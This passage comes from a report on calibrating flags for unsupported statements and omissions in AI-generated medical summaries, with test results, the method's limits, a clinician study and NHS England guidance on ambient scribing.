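3. The system chooses the support score below which a summary sentence gets a red flag.
4. It chooses two thresholds for blue flags, one for importance and one for lack of coverage. A source sentence has to reach both.

For red flags, a document counts as a failure if it contains even one unsupported sentence without a flag. The system chooses the threshold that produces the fewest flags while satisfying

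$$\frac{\text{failures} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

Here *n* is the number of calibration documents and α is the highest acceptable failure rate. The extra 1 counts the next, unseen document as a failure. With 350 documents and an α of 0.15, the system can accept at most 51 failures. That limit guarantees that, on average, no more than 15% of new documents will contain an unsupported sentence without a flag.

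The omission thresholds are harder to set because there are 441 possible pairs, and trying them all and keeping the best could select one that did well by luck. The system therefore tests the pairs in an order fixed in advance, starting with the pair that flags the whole source. For each pair, it tests whether the true average share of omissions without a flag could be above 15%, and it stops at the first pair for which it can't rule that out. Of the pairs that passed, it uses the one with the fewest flags. This gives 95% confidence that the chosen pair meets the 15% limit.

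Setting the thresholds one at a time doesn't work. When the researchers set the importance threshold first and then added a coverage threshold, the system failed to flag between 19% and 50% of omissions, depending on the documents. The test also needs at least 19 calibration documents. With fewer, even a perfect result can't rule out a rate above 15%, so the system flags every source sentence.

The researchers tested this on summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, with α at 0.15 for both errors:

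| Source documents | Documents with an unsupported sentence left unflagged | Summary sentences flagged | Average share of omissions left unflagged | Source sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 12.2% | 14% | 5.7% | 15 (29%) |
| Hospital stays | 12.5% | 14% | 10.4% | 71 (62%) |
| Chest X-ray reports | 5.7% | 24% | 2.0% | 2 (26%) |
| Discharge records from one health system | 12.8% | 23% | 9.1% | 236 (66%) |
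| Biomedical articles | 6.8% | 8% | 7.4% | 122 (72%) |

Both errors stayed within the limit on average for every kind of document. Checking the red flags means rereading at most a quarter of a summary, but checking the blue flags for a long document means rereading most of the source. At five seconds per sentence, a clinician would need about 20 minutes to read the 236 flagged sentences for one discharge summary. A system can easily guarantee the limit on omissions if it is allowed to flag nearly everything, so the number of flags is as important a result as the error rate.

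An evaluator who sets the same α for both errors, such as 15%, is also being much more lenient about omissions. The limit for false statements counts documents with any unflagged error, while the limit for omissions allows a share of the omissions in every document to go unflagged. In 16 of the hospital-stay documents, GPT-5 found 279 omissions, or about 17 per document, so leaving a tenth of them unflagged means nearly two per document. Depending on the collection, between 56% and 94% of the long documents had at least one unflagged omission.

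The guarantee holds only if new documents resemble the calibration set, and it holds on average, so it could fail for one ward or one group of patients. It also applies to errors as GPT-5 labels them. Two clinicians independently labeled a small number of the consultations. The share of omissions with no flag was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0%, above the limit, by the other's. GPT-5 and its judge come from the same family and may miss the same false statements. When the researchers simulated these shared misses, the failure rate rose to 27% on the discharge records.

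Severity affects only whether an item is classed as important or unimportant. An allergy and a follow-up date count the same if both are important, and the researchers leave severity weights to future work. They suggest a lower α where omissions are harmful, such as in medication plans at discharge, and a higher α where a later reader will still check the source. A hospital could use the cost rule to choose α, which does not itself measure harm.

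In a preliminary study, three clinicians did 75 reviews, about half of them with the flags. Without flags, they found 50.4% of the omissions. With flags, either the clinician or a flag identified 79.0%, but this includes omissions that were flagged and that the clinician ignored. The clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3%, and the increase from 50.4% could be due to chance. Reviews took about 11 minutes with or without flags. The flags alone covered 56.7% of the omissions, well below the roughly 89% in the main tests on the same two collections. The study didn't have clinicians score the final summaries, so it is unknown whether the flags improved them.

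### What official guidance recommends

Health authorities tend to name both errors and leave the weighting to the organization that uses the product. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists both missing critical information and incorrect information as clinical hazards. NHS England asks hospitals and clinics to keep a hazard log, define their own measures of accuracy, audit notes regularly, collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer and have users approve each output before acting on it. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a law firm's commentary, dates the current version to July 29, 2026. A national registry of suppliers accompanies the guidance, but suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. The local audit therefore matters a great deal, and a clinic that measures only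 a single accuracy figure won't know whether its errors are omissions or false statements.

In *Beyond Time Saved*, which gives a doctor's personal view and not official policy, Ekstrom (2026) recommends that vendors report omission rates separately from overall accuracy, broken down by patient language, demographic group and visit complexity. Ekstrom also suggests that clinicians write their own brief version of one note in 20 before reading the AI's, because the comparison can reveal omissions that a routine review misses. Ekstrom would add extra checks for consultations that involve a serious diagnosis or several family members, because omissions matter most there.

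In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and other groups suggest exploring AI agent transcripts with a broad search first, such as one for any error, and narrowing it later. A scanner can also report a confidence level and put unexpected cases in an "other" category. This approach favors recall at the stage when checking a false flag takes only a few minutes of reading.

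They also recommend reading more of the rare but critical cases than a random sample would contain. A reviewer who does this has to correct for it when reporting an overall rate. Suppose 5% of conversations involve a mental-health crisis, and a reviewer reads 50 of those and 50 others. If summaries omit something important in ten of the crisis conversations and two of the others, the omission rate is 12% in the sample but about 4.8% across all conversations. Neither average shows the 20% rate for crisis conversations, which is probably the more useful number.

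The usual reason for putting false statements first is that time for checking is limited. *RealVuln* favors recall in its own ranking but acknowledges that teams that can investigate few alerts may prefer a more precise scanner. If a team can check only 20 alerts a week and 60% of them are false, it may find fewer real flaws than it would with a scanner that misses more flaws but whose alerts are usually correct.

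There is also a practical reason to ask people to certify only that a record is true, as California does with AI-drafted police reports. An officer can check every sentence against the recording, but can't certify that the report is complete until there is agreement on what it should contain.
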